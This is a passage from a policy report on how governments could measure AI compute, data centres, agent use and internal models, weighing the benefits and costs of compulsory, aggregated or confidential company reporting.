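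Congress may attach the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected in December. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding to that act a group of measures on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The item doesn't name the Chip Security Act, so the endorsement may not include it.

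Location checks would do little to improve estimates of past smuggling, because most of the smuggled chips left the United States before any rule required such checks. For later years, a published count of chips that had stopped responding to the checks would be far better evidence than a detection rate taken from tax evasion. The count would be an upper limit on how many of the covered chips had been diverted, since some would be broken or in storage.

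Customs services could help with older shipments, because they hold the individual declarations behind the national trade totals. If Malaysia listed the servers it had imported and American exporters supplied the serial numbers, inspectors could check which servers were still there. China has little reason to join such an exchange of records, so inspectors could tell that a server had left Malaysia but not where it had gone.

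### Cloud companies and electricity records

A cloud company knows which customers rent its chips, how many they rent and for how long. If it had to report its largest customers, officials would learn who uses computing capacity as well as who owns it. The threshold could be enough capacity to perform 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, which is about 1,600 H100s running all quarter at 40% utilisation. A developer could stay below the threshold by renting 1,000 chips from each of two companies, so the regulator would have to add up each customer's use across companies. That works only if every company checks its customers' real identities.

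In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers and reports on any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives exporters a reason to ask whether a foreign data centre serves Chinese companies, but it doesn't create a general customer register.

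There is also no comprehensive public database of data centre locations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of Colossus in Memphis found differences between company announcements and satellite images. Any requirement for companies to report this information would therefore need outside checks.

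Satellite images make such checks cheap for large sites. According to the federation, commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $100 per square kilometre and five square kilometres per site, imaging 184 sites once would cost about $92,000. But the method works best for campuses of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller centres may be in ordinary city buildings with no distinctive features.

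Electricity records cover data centres even in buildings that look like offices, because those buildings still have meters. The EU already requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year. The Commission publishes totals but keeps individual reports confidential. Adding a question about AI chips would make those totals much more useful to trackers, because the current data do not distinguish sites that train models from sites that store company records.

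### Identifiers for agents

Websites could count agents' visits more reliably if agents signed their requests. An agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. A program that copies the name of ChatGPT's bot can't produce a valid signature. Cloudflare and OpenAI have adopted one such scheme, Web Bot Auth, and in 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, began work on a common version. Adoption is voluntary, and most products in the AI Agent Index lacked a stable identifier.

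A signature of this kind identifies the operator, so it can show how many requests come from OpenAI's agents but not how many agents sent them. Counting agents would require a separate identifier for each one, which creates a privacy problem. If an agent comparing prices at thirty shops uses the same identifier at each, a network company can count it once, but the shops can also combine their records and track its owner across the web. Using a different identifier at each shop gives the owner more privacy but makes the network company count thirty agents.

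Agent developers could avoid this problem by counting agents on their own servers and publishing only the result, such as the largest number running at once in a month. They would have to agree on what counts as one agent, and outsiders would have to trust the figures.

Regulators can also use public software data without waiting for developers. Stein tested monitoring payment tools in a project with the UK government's financial authorities. Such data can give early notice. For example, an unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions in April and August 2025. Stein could also locate some downloads by internet address and found that about half of use was in the United States. Payment companies could add data on purchases that downloads don't show, because they record the transactions themselves.

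### Questions that statistical offices could ask

Stein observes that user surveys often don't distinguish using a language model from using an agent. A statistical office could ask people whether, in the past week, an AI system had sent a message, changed a file or bought something on their behalf. People can answer without knowing what an agent is, though they would still miss agents that work unseen inside other software.

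A business survey is the most practical way to measure private deployment, because no single company knows about all the hospitals and banks that run open-weight models. The office could ask firms whether they run a language model on machines they control. If 10,000 randomly chosen firms answered and 5% said yes, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. The office would have to send the question to whoever manages each firm's computers, since a finance director may not know.

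The Census Bureau and Eurostat already run suitable surveys, so adding a question to them would cost much less than building a new tracker. But showing a trend would take at least two rounds, and neither survey would reach armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have seen confidential records in cases besides METR's work at Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR has also carried out a risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Government testers in Britain and the United States have examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them.

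Trackers would benefit most from a simple figure that every company reports in the same form, such as the number of months by which its best internal model leads its best public one. SB 53 requires developers to say how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. Until a law like it passes, a company can stop working with outside evaluators when their findings become inconvenient.

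### The argument for compulsory reporting

The case for making companies report can be set out in five claims:

1. Governments and the public need the data to make important decisions.
2. The data exist.
3. The companies that hold them will not volunteer them.
4. Compulsory reports would be accurate.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs.

If all five are true of a figure, a government has good reason to demand it. They are true of only some of the missing figures.

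A figure is needed only if it could change a decision. An electricity planner would build differently for 10 gigawatts of new demand than for 30. But a government that would spend the same amount on catching smugglers whether they moved 290,000 or 1.6 million H100e has little use for a more precise estimate. This is an argument against broad demands for "transparency". If regulators have to name the decision each question would inform, they will ask fewer questions and get better answers.

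Some of the missing data do not exist in a usable form. Developers know how much computing a training run used because they had to schedule it. But Charnock and colleagues expect setup, including building and reconciling an inventory, to account for much of the cost of reporting on internal models, which suggests that some companies don't have a complete list of these models. Nobody has a list of all the private copies of an open-weight model. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, an older report, found that no country had sufficient data on its national AI computing capacity.

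Companies volunteer some data. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, and Anthropic let METR publish an unreleased model's score. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage more disclosure by offering energy and better security in exchange for information about internal systems. But a company that publishes alone helps its competitors and learns nothing from them, so each may prefer not to publish even if all would accept a rule that applied to everyone. California's legislature concluded that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. Mandatory reporting can also discourage voluntary disclosure, because companies may treat the legal minimum as enough, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge for their own proposals.

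The argument is weakest on accuracy, because those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to evade reporting. Smugglers won't file reports, and a developer could stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations or understate the risks of a model that no outsider can test. The penalties are also small. California can charge at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. New York can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations.

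Evasion would affect some figures much more than others. If every legal owner reported its chips and no smuggler did, then by Epoch AI's median estimate the world total would be only about 3% too low, but China's would be about a third too low. Compulsory reporting therefore works well for measuring what large, legal companies do but poorly for measuring smuggling.

Governments can make false reporting harder by asking both sides of a transaction to report it. If a cloud company reports that it rented out 100,000 chips and the customer reports 60,000, the regulator knows to investigate the discrepancy. California and New York also require companies to keep the unredacted versions of their public documents for five years, so an investigator can later compare what a company knew with what it published. California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether outsiders could verify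 which companies and models the law covers. Outsiders often can't do so now, because coverage depends on training compute, which developers keep secret.

### What reporting would cost

Privacy is a serious objection to collecting conversations but a weak one to collecting totals. Measuring AI use in hospitals requires a count of the people who use it, not a record of what doctors type. If a law made developers store conversations in order to count them, they would have to break their contracts with customers who prohibit storage. Even totals can expose someone if the group is small. If a region has only one hospital, the number of hospitals using AI there reveals whether that hospital does, so a statistical office would have to combine regions.

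Trade secrets are a stronger reason for confidentiality, at least for a while. The short delay that Charnock and colleagues propose would protect plans for a new model, but it would leave trackers with outdated figures. Total computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a figure published six months late would be a little over half the current one. That is acceptable for a historical series, but not for an official who must decide now how much power the grid needs.

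Reports can create security risks. A government office that holds risk summaries from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies, and a breach would expose several companies at once. The best protection is to collect less. A regulator that only wants the size of an internal model's lead doesn't need a description of the systems that monitor the model. The location of a huge data centre is less sensitive than its internal layout and security arrangements, because anyone can buy a satellite image that shows the location but not the rest.

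Reporting also costs money, which burdens small firms most. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of a $500 million company's revenue and 20% of a $10 million company's. California and New York avoid most of this problem by limiting the heaviest duties to large developers, but an efficient small company could build a strong model without meeting either state's threshold. Surveying a random sample of small firms would fill part of this gap at a fraction of the cost, though it could easily miss a firm that had built such a model.

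The objection that governments could misuse the data is harder to answer with a technical fix. A register of who rents computing power could help officials find dangerous projects, but it could also help them put pressure on a newspaper, a political opponent or a company out of favour. Oversight and political pressure can be closely connected, as in China, where a service must register before launch with the same authority that polices online speech. Limits on who may see the data help only while the government respects them. This is a good reason to give the task to a statistical office with strict confidentiality rules where totals are enough, and never to collect the names of ordinary users.

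Given these objections, only a few figures are worth requiring companies to disclose: the training compute of the largest models, the capacity and location of the largest sites, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Large companies already have the first two and could work out the third from tests they run anyway. For agents and private deployments, surveys and sector regulators are likely to produce better data with less loss of privacy than mandatory disclosure would.

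### Publish everything, publish totals, or tell only a regulator

Full publication would help trackers most, because their maintainers could check each entry and combine it with other data. It works well for facts that reveal little about a company's methods, such as the existence of a 500 MW data centre or a model's training compute to the nearest power of ten, but poorly for safeguards and research methods.

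Published totals protect individual companies better, but only if they cover enough companies. If a regulator published the combined computing capacity of two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five developers, each would learn only the sum of the other four. So few companies have leading internal models that even an anonymous range could identify one. If the regulator reported leads of "one to six months", staff in the industry might well guess which company had the six-month lead. Totals work well for chips, people and businesses because there are many of each.

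Confidential reports can improve oversight without informing the public, which is roughly what happens under SB 53. They could even leave the public knowing less if companies answered every question from outsiders by saying they had already told the regulator.

A regulator could still use confidential figures to correct public estimates. Suppose it knew the true training compute of 20 models and found that Epoch AI's estimates were, on average, 1.5 times the true values. It could publish only that factor, which would let Epoch AI adjust its whole series without revealing any company's number. New York's office could probably include such a comparison in its first yearly report in 2028, if it used its power to add reporting requirements and collected the figures in time.
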